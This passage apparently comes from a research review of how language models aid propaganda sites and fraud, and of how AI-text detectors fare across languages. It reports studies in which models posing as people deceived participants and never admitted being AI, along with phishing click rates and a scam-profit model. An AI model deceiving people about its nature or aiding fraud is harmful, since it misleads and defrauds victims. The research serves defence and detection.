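These cases show what operators did with a model but not what they would have achieved without one. The best available comparison is *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025), which studied DC Weekly, a Russian influence operation's website that posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023, the site copied articles word for word from outlets such as The Gateway Pundit and RT, often replacing only the name of the source. From 20 September it published rewritten versions. One of the first still carried a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it, which let the researchers date the change.

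Researchers collected 22,889 articles that the site published from April to November 2023, a period in which it switched from copying articles to using a language model. Daily output after the switch was 2.4 times as high as before it. The researchers left the two months just before the switch out of the comparison because the site had slowed down then, and including them would have exaggerated the effect. The increase is notable because copying already takes almost no work. Notes left in the articles suggest that the operators also had a model score possible source articles for importance, which may explain the extra output. The researchers could not rule out that the operators had also changed something else, such as staff or budget.

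The site's articles also began to mention guns and crime more. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for whether an article mentioned guns rose from 0.29 in June to 0.69 in October, and the score for crime rose from 0.61 to 0.83. Both increases remained after the researchers allowed for coverage of Ukraine and Israel. Because a model could give any source the slant the operators wanted, they no longer depended on outlets that already had that slant and could draw on Fox News and Russian-language state media.

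The claim that the site covered a wider range of topics is less well supported. The researchers estimated how each article divided among 28 topics, calculated the entropy H = −Σ p<sub>i</sub> log p<sub>i</sub>, where p<sub>i</sub> is the share of topic i, and averaged the results. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. But this measures how many topics a single article mixes, so a site with 28 articles, each on a different topic, would score close to zero.

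To measure persuasion, Wack and colleagues took ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to American adults in a survey with 880 usable responses. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible the website seemed. Articles from both periods raised agreement well above the baseline. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and credibility ratings were practically the same (a difference of 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, p = 0.51). The result is consistent with the earlier experiment in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein and colleagues, 2024).

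DC Weekly's operators more than doubled their output with no measurable change in persuasiveness. The survey participants read the articles because they were asked to, so the survey did not test whether the site could reach readers. DC Weekly owed its influence to more than a dozen invented stories that its operators planted, such as one about luxury yachts that President Zelenskyy had supposedly bought. Tens of thousands of social media users and some members of the US Congress repeated these stories. The site's routine articles, which were rewritten news, mainly served to make it look real. The operators used an early model and published in English, so the results for output and persuasiveness may not hold for a 2026 model writing Slovak.

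### A French-language network and its leaked instructions

In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) compared 2,646 French articles from 84 websites with 2,385 human-written articles on similar subjects from the press group SIPA Ouest-France. Many of the websites imitated established media. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, and Insikt Group, a threat research team, had linked the sites to a pro-Russian operation known as Storm-1516. The articles from these sites date from December 2024 to December 2025.

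They had a model search the articles for instructions or remarks that the generating model had left behind. It found some on 50 of the 84 sites and sorted them into three groups:

- In 115 articles, the generating model commented on its task, for example by noting that the original article had not mentioned President Macron.
- In 81 articles, nearly all on one site, it claimed a role such as that of an expert with over 30 years of experience.
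- In 42 articles, fragments of English appeared in the French text.

Together these make up 9% of the collection. The figures are approximate because the researchers did not check the search against human judgements. Some of the English may not come from a language model, because one of their examples, an invitation to subscribe and get the latest posts by email, is also a stock phrase on blogs.

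The most revealing find was a model-generated checklist of how the output followed ten instructions. These included rewriting a source article in French so that it looked different, leaving out the names of other media, condemning Macron, Zelenskyy and the Ukrainian military leadership, bringing up French economic problems and speaking well of Putin. The whole collection fits these instructions. On average, 11% of an article's sentences contained quotations, compared with 32% in the mainstream press, and the articles were more negative and more opinionated. But the two collections also differ in purpose and origin, and a human propagandist with the same instructions might have written much the same way, so these differences are not signs of machine authorship.

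Repetition was easier to measure. After removing exact duplicates, the researchers found that nearly 10% of the articles shared more than half of their sentences with another article in the collection, compared with 2.5% in the mainstream press. The operators still reused a good deal of text unchanged, even though their model could have reworded it.

Finally, Icard and colleagues tried to identify the model behind the propaganda. Insikt Group had named three versions of Llama 3, an open-weight model that operators can run on their own computers. The test relies on the observation that models asked to rewrite a text change machine text less than human text. For an original t<sub>1</sub> and its rewrite t<sub>2</sub>, the similarity is 1 − lev(t<sub>1</sub>, t<sub>2</sub>) / max(|t<sub>1</sub>|, |t<sub>2</sub>|), where lev is the minimum number of single-character edits that turn one into the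 other and |t| is the length of a text. If Llama generated the propaganda, it should change the propaganda less than it changes the press articles.

All three Llama versions changed the propaganda less than the press articles, but so did Mistral and a model derived from it, which nobody had suspected, and Mistral showed the largest gap. Gemma changed the propaganda more, and Qwen showed no significant difference. The researchers conclude that Llama 3 was probably involved and Mistral possibly. Read more cautiously, the test supports machine authorship but does little to narrow down which model was used. The method can only rank the models that researchers choose to test, and here they tried seven fairly small ones and none of the large commercial ones. The effect was also small, since an article's origin accounted for only about 2% of the variation in similarity.

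### Tracing a campaign when style proves nothing

In these cases, investigators never identified who was behind a campaign by the style of its text. Even a perfect detector would have shown only that a model wrote the text, which is also true of much legitimate text. The table lists the evidence investigators used or could have used instead.

| Evidence | What it can show | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
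| Account records at a model's provider | Who requested a text, in which language, and what else they requested | The provider |
| Instructions left in published articles | That a model rewrote the article, and the slant that the operator ordered | Anyone who saved the page |
| Sentences shared between sites | That the sites probably use the same material or system | Anyone with a large enough collection |
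| Matching facts, quotations, images and dates | Which original an article is based on | Anyone who can search for the original |
| Author photos, affiliations and contact details | That an author or a list of experts is false | Any editor |
| Domain and hosting records | When a site appeared, and which sites may belong together | Mostly security researchers |

Account records are the strongest of these. Nimmo said that OpenAI could not have connected the Chinese operation's Spanish articles to its English posts on X without seeing how its operators used AI. The people behind Sneer Review had ChatGPT write a performance review of their work, and the steps it described closely matched what OpenAI observed on social media. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes other accounts that had the model edit work reports, and those reports revealed how the operators tried to avoid exposure.

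Such records exist only where a company runs the model. Operators who run Llama on their own machines, as Insikt Group believes the French-language network did, leave no prompts for a provider to find. Operators also switch providers. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI linked one of its earlier cases to an operation that its competitor Anthropic had exposed, which it could do only because Anthropic had published the details. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says the company also shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate.

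A newsroom without access to such records can still match rewritten articles to their originals. Wack and colleagues did this for DC Weekly, whose articles had the same facts, quotations and pictures as the originals and appeared on the same day. The method works in any language in which the originals are searchable, however fluent the rewriting is. Saving pages early also helps. All of the French-language sites have since shut down, and the researchers could collect only what was still online.

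The absence of leaked instructions proves nothing, since at least 34 of the 84 French-language sites showed none. Careful operators will presumably leave fewer in future. Shared sentences are not conclusive either, because ordinary newspapers reprint news agency reports. Two or three independent signs that point to the same operator are much stronger evidence than a high detector score.

### Does the supply of text limit disinformation?

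Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in a 2023 essay that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown. They say people who want false content have always been able to find plenty, most people see little of it, and adding more does not make anyone want it. In their view, demand and distribution limit a campaign. Others are more alarmed, and their argument is most plausible for languages with few speakers and for local audiences, where there may be little existing false content and few fact-checkers.

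Those alarmed by machine text often point to its growing supply. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) cites a count of over 1,200 AI-generated fake news websites by 2024, a tenfold increase. Simon and his co-authors can easily reply that a count of websites does not measure how many people read them. It also does not show how many of the sites are in small languages, where more supply would matter most.

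On distribution, most of the cases support the sceptics. *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (OpenAI, 2024), the company's first report on such operations, found no significant increase in their audience due to its services, and generated posts and comments have mostly failed to find readers since. The alarmed side can answer that good text sometimes helps a campaign reach readers, as when editors accepted the Iranian operators' articles and so gave them access to other people's audiences. A chatbot may also pass on propaganda to people who never visit the site it came from. *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) reports an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. When its testers asked about pro-Kremlin falsehoods as ordinary users might, Claude repeated the false claim 15% of the time and cited Russian state-affiliated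 media every time. But established state media differ from machine-written websites, so the audit shows that propaganda can reach people through a chatbot, not that better text helps it do so.

The sceptics also hold that quality matters little, because crude fakes already work on people who are inclined to believe them. The survey about DC Weekly fits this view, since rewritten articles were no more persuasive than copied ones. So does a study by Daepp and eight colleagues (2025), who interviewed fact-checkers, officials, influencers, political consultants and others in Taiwan and India. They concluded that deception was neither the main reason for using AI in propaganda nor its main effect. If so, whether a text passes for human may matter less than this debate assumes.

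Cost is a better argument for alarm. A state can pay translators, but a small firm selling influence campaigns may not be able to. In Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), an investigator at the company Alethea said generative AI had lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to offer such services. OpenAI thought the Iranian operation looked like the work of such a firm. More sellers could mean more campaigns against targets no state would have bothered with, such as a mayor or a regional employer. That is a reasonable inference, but none of the cases here documents it.

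The case for concern about small languages is that few outsiders can write Latvian or Georgian well, which used to keep foreign operators out, and a model removes that barrier. Because the public is small, a single local Facebook group may reach much of a town, and if no fact-checker works in the language, nobody corrects the story. Sceptics can reply that an operator still needs access to that group, and that people in small countries are no keener on falsehoods than anyone else. The translation tests also showed that models are weakest in the languages where foreign writers are hardest to find, so the saving is smallest where it would matter most, though this objection weakens as models improve.

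The documented cases cannot show what fluent machine text adds in a small language, because their texts are in English, Spanish, German, French and Persian. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) describes the nearest example, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, part of Russia's state media, who used Claude to produce articles. That editor presumably already knew the audience and its languages and gained mainly speed. More broadly, DiResta holds that AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion remains in question.

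The lack of known cases in small languages is weak evidence that there are none. OpenAI could rate Dark Clark so highly because fact-checkers, governments and a politician had reacted in public. The same recording in a language without fact-checkers might deceive as many people and still score 1 or 2. A comparison like the one of DC Weekly, but of a small-language site that switched from human translators to a model, would be more informative than another count of websites. The sceptics currently have the better evidence on large languages, but neither side has much evidence on small ones.

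## Judging what fluent machine text adds to fraud

A fraud can make money even if it convinces only one reader in a thousand, a rate at which an influence campaign would have failed. Fraud also takes place in private messages that fact-checkers don't see, and the conversation may go on for weeks before the fraudster asks for a payment.

Clumsy wording used to help people spot fraud, and a gang that wanted to talk to victims in Estonian or Japanese had to find staff who spoke the language. Language models weaken both protections, but fraudsters still need working contact details, accounts that can receive money and ways to launder it, all of which police can target directly. *A surge in scams costs Estonian people 29 million euros*, from Estonia's state cyber agency, RIA, describes an October 2025 operation against a network that supplied fraudsters with phone numbers. Latvian police seized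 40,000 active SIM cards. The network had contributed to losses of over €5 million in Estonia, Latvia and Austria.

### Clicks on machine-written phishing

Spear phishing is phishing tailored to a particular person or group. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested it on 101 students and other people with university ties, who had signed up expecting targeted marketing emails. They randomly assigned the participants to four groups of about 25 and recorded who clicked the link in the email.

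| Email | Tailoring | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Existing spam, edited until email programs accepted it | Slight, with a mention of a research seminar | 12% |
| Written by human experts | One email about research jobs for the whole group | 54% |
| Written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Based on an automatic web search about each person | 54% |
| Written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with human corrections | Same | 56% |

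The automated emails did about as well as the experts' email. But with groups this small, the margin of error on 54% is about 20 points either way, so the test could have missed a sizeable difference. The gap between 12% and 54% is too large to be chance, but it doesn't measure the effect of fluency, because the emails also differed in subject and tailoring. Asked for reasons, about 40% of respondents in the two AI groups said that personal relevance had made them trust the email. Spelling, grammar and layout did not make respondents trust the AI emails more than the experts' email.

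A Reuters investigation, republished by Carrier Management (2025), tested chatbot-written phishing on older people, again with Heiding's help. Reporters generated several dozen emails with five chatbots and picked the nine that seemed most convincing. According to MediaPost, about 11% of the 108 unpaid volunteers (roughly 12 people) clicked. The test had no comparison group, so it can't show whether emails written by a person would have drawn fewer clicks. Two of the five emails that drew clicks came from Meta AI, two from Grok and one from Claude, but according to International Finance, the test was not designed to compare chatbots.

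Both tests counted clicks, but many people who click never enter a password or pay. Researchers can't ethically steal money from participants to find out how many would. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) has people rate generated and real phishing emails in a survey instead of sending the emails to their intended targets. This measures how suspicious an email seems to someone who has nothing to lose.

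### A week of chat with a model

In a romance-baiting scam, a fraudster spends weeks winning someone's affection or friendship by text message and then recommends a fake investment platform. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, tested whether a model could build the necessary trust. Participants agreed to chat with two people on WhatsApp for seven days, at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was in fact a program built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and the other was a university employee with six hours of training in scammers' tactics. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

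Of the 22 people who finished, 10 (46%) installed the app the model recommended and 4 (18%) installed the one the human recommended. They also reported more trust in the model (p = 0.007). On an exact McNemar test, which is designed for paired answers, the difference in installations is significant only if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the model's (p = 0.03). If one of them didn't, p rises to 0.07. The requests also differed, since the human recommended a puzzle app and the model a productivity app.

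The researchers point out that the human partners in their experiment lacked the months of practice that real scammers have. The experiment is good evidence that a model from early 2025 could pass as a person for a week among people who did not expect a machine, but much weaker evidence that it would beat a professional scammer. It also does not show that fluency gave the model an advantage, because all participants reported proficiency in English and the human partners presumably wrote it well. Participants praised the model's attention. They sent it most of their messages, and one called its company "almost addictive".

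### How scam networks use models

Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 insiders, most of them low-level workers whom traffickers had forced into scam compounds in Southeast Asia. They asked about AI in 34 interviews from late 2024 onwards, and all 34 people reported daily use of ChatGPT. Workers used it to polish drafts, suggest replies and translate into languages such as Arabic, Portuguese and Italian. People still ran the conversations, and senior specialists took over when it was time to extract money.

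The paper estimates that 87% of the labour is scripted chat that a model could take over. That figure comes from one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, so it may not hold elsewhere. Insiders said the main obstacle to full automation was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model billed by the message.

By 2026 at least one network had automated part of the chat. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes Date Bait, a fake dating service run from Cambodia that targeted men in Indonesia. A chatbot posing as a receptionist greeted people who clicked on an advertisement, and human operators using ChatGPT took part in the later stages. The network also employed Indonesian speakers, and ChatGPT translated between them and their Chinese-speaking supervisors, so the model removed a language barrier within the gang as well as between the gang and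 its victims.

In False Witness, another case in the same report, the scammers posed as American lawyers who could recover money lost to earlier scams. They used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages to and from their targets, and sometimes asked for "American English". Here the model probably did supply language skills the gang lacked. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reports similar translation by a network that combined romance, investment and gambling scams with threats from fake police.

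OpenAI estimates that Date Bait and the network exposed in July each dealt with hundreds of targets. The estimates are based on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, and OpenAI could not verify the losses they mentioned. OpenAI also thinks targeted advertising was a key reason people responded to Date Bait. These reports document what criminals use models for, but they can't show how much the same gangs would have earned without the models.

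### Losses in Japanese, Estonian and Finnish

Many people considered Japanese a barrier to foreign fraudsters. In FRIDAY DIGITAL's *AI-Driven Phishing Scams*, Makiko Morisawa of Japan's National Consumer Affairs Center says that unnatural Japanese used to make phishing easy to spot, but that the sentences are now much more natural. The Star's *Over 80 per cent of scam emails globally targeted Japan in May* (2025) reports that Proofpoint, an email security company, found that 81.4% of the scam emails it analysed targeted Japanese speakers, and attributed this to generative AI. Proofpoint analysed only 240 million of the 770 million scam emails it counted that month. More importantly, the percentage measures who the emails targeted and doesn't show how they were written.

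Official figures confirm an increase, though losses from bank fraud grew less than the number of phishing reports. The annual cyber threat report from Japan's National Police Agency, *令和７年におけるサイバー空間をめぐる脅威の情勢等について* (2026), gives 2,454,297 phishing reports for 2025, up from about 1.71 million the year before. Losses from fraudulent online bank transfers, about nine-tenths of which involved phishing, rose by about 20% to ¥10.4 billion. There were 4,747 such cases, still fewer than the 5,578 in 2023. Brokerage customers fared worse, as criminals made ¥740.8 billion of trades through hijacked accounts, although this total combines purchases and sales and does not measure customers' losses.

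Hiratsuka (2025), in *フィッシングの現状と対策の最新動向（2025年版）*, a talk for Japan's anti-phishing council, dates Japan's surge in phishing to about 2018, when criminals began sending the emails in bulk, well before ChatGPT. The talk also blames the shift to online shopping and Japan's weak spam filtering for the long-term growth, but it does not list better Japanese as a cause. The council's count of reports has since fallen from 224,693 in September 2025 to 72,370 in June 2026, a figure reported in emailexpert's *Japan's anti-phishing council ties June surge to hijacked ISP mailboxes*. The council leaves out some emails that filters have already caught, so the two months may not be comparable. Either way, the number of reports is a poor measure of what fluent text contributes to phishing.

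The police report does describe one clear case of fraudsters using a model to overcome a language barrier. A group in India ran a scam with fake computer warnings against people in Japan and used generative AI to choose targets, create the warnings and translate into Japanese. Indian police arrested six suspects in May 2025. Losses from internet-enabled fraud in Japan have kept rising, and MLex's *Japan ransomware cases, internet-enabled fraud losses hit records* (2026) reports a 45% increase to ¥176 billion in the first half of 2026. But that total covers many kinds of fraud and does not separate out the cases that involved a model.

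Estonia looks like the clearest case of a small language offering less protection against fraud, largely because scammers recruited people who speak it. People there lost €29 million to fraud in 2025, three times as much as the year before, and RIA speaks of the collapse of the language barrier. RIA's *Cyberspace in 2025* explains that foreign call centres had hired Estonian speakers, and that a single scam often involved two or three of them. Criminals also used AI for phishing emails, messages and websites, but nobody has published how much of the €29 million those brought in.

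Finland's national cyber security centre warned that fluent Finnish text is easier to produce than ever and that criminals can easily use AI to refine a translated message (NCSC-FI, 2025). Even so, its parent agency, Traficom (2026), described the overall situation in the first half of 2026 as stable, although phishing and break-ins to Microsoft 365 accounts increased. The evidence from all three countries shows that criminals can now write these languages well, but not that this ability caused the rise in losses.

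### When conversations become cheap

Cheaper labour could matter more than better wording. Suppose a fraudster sends N messages, each costing c. A share r of recipients reply, each conversation costs k, and a share p of those who reply pay m. The expected return is N × [r(pm − k) − c]. The inputs in this example are all assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic.

| | Human labour | Model |
|---|---|---|
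| Messages sent (assumed) | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Cost per message (assumed) | $0.01 | $0.01 |
| Reply rate (assumed) | 1% | 1% |
| Cost per conversation (assumed) | $25 | $2.50 |
| Payment rate among those who reply (assumed) | 2% | 2% |
| Amount kept per payment, after laundering (assumed) | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Income from 100 conversations | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Total cost | $2,600 | $350 |
| Expected return | −$600 | $1,650 |

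The model turns a loss into a profit without deceiving any more people. If better wording raised the reply rate to 1.5% (assumed) and changed nothing else, the fraudster with human staff would lose more, $850, because each conversation costs $25 and brings in $20 on average. Clumsy wording may have saved such fraudsters money by putting off sceptical people early.

Cheap conversations also change who is worth targeting. The fraudster with human staff breaks even if 2.6% of those who reply pay, compared with only 0.35% for the one with a model. Gressel and colleagues found that scammers drop people who have little money or keep expressing doubts, to save labour for better prospects. With a cheap enough model, scammers would have less reason to drop these people or to ignore speakers of languages too small to justify hiring staff. The insiders' remarks about cost suggest that the compounds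 did not have a model that cheap by 2025.

In a more detailed estimate, Heiding and colleagues concluded that AI could raise phishing profits by up to 50 times. They assumed $136 per successful fraud and used data from legitimate online marketing for the share of clicks that lead to a payment. With their middle value for that share, 2.35%, and Russian wages, the fully automated emails would earn about $95 an hour and the experts' email would lose $2 an hour. But this calculation counts 30 minutes of the experts' time for every recipient, although they wrote one email for the whole group. If those 30 minutes are spread over 25 people, the experts would earn about $81 an hour under the same assumptions. Automation therefore has a large advantage mainly where the targets have too little in common for one email to suit them all. The researchers also left out the work of turning a click into money,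 so they consider all their profit figures too high.

### What to check instead of grammar

Good grammar is no longer a reason to trust a message that claims to come from a bank, though mistakes are still suspicious. RIA now tells Estonians that they can't rely on poor Estonian to recognise a scam. The sender's address is a better clue, and it was the most common reason for suspicion among participants in Heiding and colleagues' study, but it can fail too. The Japanese council's report for June 2026 describes a wave of phishing from hijacked accounts at domestic internet providers, so the addresses were real.

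Checking a payment request through a second channel works however well the fraudster writes. In November 2025, an Estonian company paid about €50,000 to fraudsters after receiving an invoice that appeared to come from a long-standing supplier and gave new bank details. Calling the supplier on a number the company already had would probably have prevented this. A number taken from the message or given by a caller is not safe to use for this check. In one common Estonian phone scam, a second fraudster calls to warn that the first caller was a fraudster and urges the victim to log in to their bank at once to stop the theft. RIA also recommends that two employees approve every invoice.

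Delaying payments gives people time to make such checks. Fraudsters with access to the accounts of the Estonian manufacturer Hekotek made 52 transfers worth a total of €1.6 million within two hours, and the company recovered only part of the money. A waiting period for large transfers to new recipients might have stopped most of them, though it would also delay some legitimate payments.

Romance scams are harder to stop this way because the victim trusts the fraudster and may not want to check. Asking whether the other person is a machine does not help. Gressel and colleagues set up GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to pose as a person and asked each, in several ways, whether it was an AI; none of their replies disclosed that they were. A short video call proves little, since insiders described face-swapping as routine. A bank may have a better chance of stopping the scam if it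 holds a customer's first large transfer to an unfamiliar investment platform and asks the customer about it.

Some protections require nothing of the recipient. According to NCSC-FI (2026), Finnish regulation has almost completely stopped scam calls that display a false Finnish number. Hiratsuka recommends passkeys, which replace passwords and do not work on a fake site, and brand logos that appear only next to authenticated emails. These measures protect speakers of every language equally. But most research on detecting phishing emails concerns English, according to *PhishLLM* by Meléndez, Ptaszynski and Masui, so filters that analyze wording may protect speakers of other languages less well.

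## Choosing and testing a detector for a given language

Commercial detectors cover few languages. Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, checked the products' support pages in October 2026 and found that Turnitin's AI detection supported seven languages, and that GPTZero, Copyleaks, Originality.ai and Pangram did not list Kazakh. Anyone who needs a detector for a language that these products don't support has to choose a published method and test it.

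### Scoring a text with a language model

Statistical detectors need no examples of machine text to learn from. They run a text through a language model, called the scoring model, and record the probability it gives each token. The simplest score is the mean log-likelihood:

L = (1/n) Σ log P(x<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>i−1</sub>)

Here n is the number of tokens and x<sub>i</sub> is the i-th token. Generators mostly pick likely tokens, so machine text tends to score closer to zero. Suppose the four tokens of a short text have probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5. With natural logarithms, L is −0.87. A less predictable text with probabilities of 0.5, 0.02, 0.25 and 0.1 scores −2.07. A detector with a threshold of −1.5 would flag only the first.

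This score also depends on the subject of the text. A machine-written article about an obscure mountain village contains many improbable names, while a person's letter of condolence may consist of stock phrases. Two newer methods correct for this by calculating the normal score at each point in the text.

At each position i, Fast-DetectGPT uses the scoring model's full list of possible next tokens to calculate the mean μ<sub>i</sub> and variance σ<sub>i</sub><sup>2</sup> of a randomly drawn token's log-probability. The score is Σ (log P(x<sub>i</sub>) − μ<sub>i</sub>) / √(Σ σ<sub>i</sub><sup>2</sup>), where P(x<sub>i</sub>) is again the probability given the earlier tokens. A high score means that the text uses likelier tokens than random draws would produce, which suggests that a machine wrote it.

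Binoculars uses two related models, usually a base model and its post-trained version. It divides the average −log P of the actual tokens by the average −log P that one model gives to tokens drawn from the other's predictions. A low ratio suggests machine text. Names in the village article raise both averages, so the ratio changes less than the raw score.

### Learning from labelled examples

Developers usually build a trained classifier from a multilingual model such as XLM-RoBERTa or mDeBERTa, which has already learned from text in about a hundred languages. They then train it further on thousands of texts labelled as human or machine until its output, a number between 0 and 1, matches the labels as closely as possible. By default, a text that scores above 0.5 counts as machine-written.

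Nobody specifies which features the classifier should use. It may rely on sentence rhythm and word choice, or on length if all the machine texts in the training set were short.

### Why both kinds can fail outside English

A statistical detector depends on a scoring model that can predict the language. Ozaman tested several scoring models on Kazakh. Binoculars reached an AUROC of 0.931 with Google's Gemma-4-E2B but only 0.509, close to chance, with Qwen3-4B. Some of Gemma's advantage may arise because Google's Gemini models generated much of the machine text. The scoring model's skill in the language also matters, as further training another model, mGPT, on Kazakh raised the AUROC of Fast-DetectGPT from 0.808 to 0.849.

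Token splitting can make the scores even less reliable. After the first pieces of a long Kazakh or Czech word, the rest are often easy to predict whether a person or a machine wrote it, so they do little to distinguish the two. A detector that reads only the first 512 tokens also covers fewer words in such a language. It is unclear how much splitting reduces accuracy, because languages whose words are split heavily usually also have weaker scoring models.

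Typical detector scores also differ between languages. *MultiSocial* (Macko, Kopal and colleagues, 2024) tested detectors on social media posts in 22 languages. One statistical method, DetectLLM-LRR, had an AUROC of 0.94 in Hungarian and 0.80 in English, although its scoring model, GPT-J, was trained mostly on English. A method can therefore sometimes work in a language where its scoring model is weak. When all the languages were pooled, however, its AUROC was only 0.75, lower than in 19 of the 22 languages taken separately. This is probably because human text in one language can score as high as machine text in another, so a threshold that works for Dutch may be useless for Hungarian.

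Trained classifiers fail in languages they were not trained on. Ozaman tested five publicly available English-trained detectors on Kazakh. TMR RoBERTa flagged 81.4% of the human passages, and its AUROC of 0.292 means it usually rated human text as more likely to be machine-written than actual machine text. HC3 RoBERTa flagged nothing. Even after Ozaman reset the thresholds on Kazakh text to allow 1% false positives, none of the five caught more than 1.3% of the machine passages.

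Translating a text into English first does not solve the problem. A machine translation is itself a kind of machine text, even when a person wrote the original. Macko and Kopal (2025), in *CEAID*, cite an experiment with human texts in seven languages, including Czech, Latvian and Swedish, in which detectors wrongly flagged the English translations more often than texts that people had written in English.

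### Twelve detectors in eight languages

*DETECTRL-X* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest multilingual comparison of the two families, with 3.46 million texts. The human texts were written before 2022 in English, German, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Russian, Arabic and Chinese. They cover six genres: academic writing, news, novels, Wikipedia, general web text and pages written to rank well in search engines. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Max generated the machine texts. Nine of the twelve detectors were statistical, and three learned from examples.

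The results are F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate, averaged over the human and machine classes. If both classes are equally large, a detector that labels every text "human" scores 33, and random guessing scores 50. The first number in each table cell uses the threshold that best separated the training texts, and the second uses a threshold set for 1% false positives.

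| Test texts | XLM-RoBERTa | mDeBERTa | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as in training | 100.0 / 99.5 | 100.0 / 99.5 | 75.9 / 59.8 |
| Unseen genre | 94.8 / 85.0 | 96.0 / 90.9 | 75.5 / 58.4 |
| Unseen generator | 99.2 / 99.1 | 99.3 / 99.2 | 75.9 / 59.8 |
| Unseen language | 96.6 / 88.4 | 97.6 / 95.7 | 73.7 / 60.5 |
| Paraphrased | 77.3 / 64.1 | 73.4 / 63.9 | 53.5 / 41.1 |
| Characters altered | 97.9 / 96.3 | 98.3 / 97.9 | 45.6 / 36.2 |
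| Various lengths | 98.9 / 98.4 | 99.2 / 98.9 | 74.9 / 66.2 |
| Machine text revised by a model | 99.9 / 99.7 | 100.0 / 99.7 | 70.5 / 51.6 |
| Average | 95.6 / 91.3 | 95.5 / 93.2 | 68.2 / 54.2 |

XLM-RoBERTa ranks first narrowly at the best threshold, but mDeBERTa is the better choice where false accusations matter, since it averages 93.2 at the strict threshold. Binoculars does worse than its F1 of 59.8 suggests. If the classes are equally large and it flags exactly 1% of human texts, that score means it catches only about 30% of machine texts.

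By the same conversion, XLM-RoBERTa at the strict threshold would catch nearly all machine texts in languages it had trained on. In unseen languages it would catch about 78%, and mDeBERTa about 92%. The distance between languages affects how well a detector transfers. Four of the detectors, examined more closely, scored an average of 19 points lower when moved from Indo-European languages to Arabic or Chinese, although mDeBERTa stayed above 95. When the training set included all eight languages, scores differed little between them, and mDeBERTa scored above 99 in each. All eight have plenty of digital text, so these results don't show how well a detector would transfer to a language with much less, such as Amharic.

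Short texts were harder to classify. The researchers cut texts to lengths between 64 and 512 tokens, and mDeBERTa's score rose from 96 on the shortest to almost 100 on the longest. Statistical detectors scored roughly 45–55 on short texts in Arabic, Russian and Chinese and 55–65 in the other languages. The difference between the languages narrowed as the texts got longer.

Paraphrasing did the most damage to the trained classifiers, and altered characters did the most damage to Binoculars. But the size of the loss depends on a classifier's training data. In Macko and Kopal's test on Central European languages, paraphrasing the text slightly raised mDeBERTa's AUROC, from 0.972 to 0.983. This is probably because half of its training texts were social media posts, and the machine versions of those posts were paraphrases of human ones.

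The classifiers' performance fell more on a new genre than on a new generator. The smaller drop on new generators is only partly reassuring, because all four generators were popular models from about the same period. A detector built for student essays is likely to perform worse on news, even if the language and the generators stay the same.

### Does training in the target language help?

Other benchmarks cover languages that DetectRL-X leaves out. Macko and Kopal tested seven Central European languages (Croatian, Czech, German, Hungarian, Polish, Slovak and Slovenian). *IndicDetect* (Devalla, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers Hindi, Telugu and Tamil. *BLUFF* (Lucas, Murtagh-White and colleagues, 2026) includes texts in 78 or 79 languages (the paper gives both numbers), most of them low-resource.

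| Benchmark | Texts | Some of the generators | Trained classifiers | Statistical detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiSocial, Macko and colleagues | Posts from five platforms, 22 languages | GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini | AUROC 0.95–0.98 | AUROC 0.72–0.75 |
| CEAID, Macko and Kopal | News and posts, 7 languages | GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 | AUROC 0.96–0.98 | AUROC 0.69–0.79 |
| IndicDetect, Devalla and colleagues | Academic, news, creative and film texts, 3 languages | GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 | F1 83–96 (XLM-RoBERTa) | F1 49–78 |
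| BLUFF, Lucas and colleagues | News and fact-checks, 78–79 languages | GPT-4.1, o1, Llama 4 | F1 80–93 on low-resource languages | Not tested |

The IndicDetect figures are averages over unseen genres, unseen generators and altered texts, which are harder conditions than those behind the other figures. The BLUFF figures are for classifiers trained on all languages together. Differences between the rows are therefore weak evidence of which language is hardest.

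Macko and Kopal measured the effect of the training language most directly. They trained classifiers on every combination of five languages, keeping the total amount of training text the same. On German test texts, classifiers trained only on German had an average AUROC of 0.970, and those trained only on Polish had 0.925. On Polish texts, Polish training gave 0.968 and German training 0.932. Training on the target language therefore raised AUROC by about 0.04. Mixing languages helped with transfer, as classifiers trained on all five averaged 0.967 over the whole test, compared with 0.933 to 0.954 for those trained on one.

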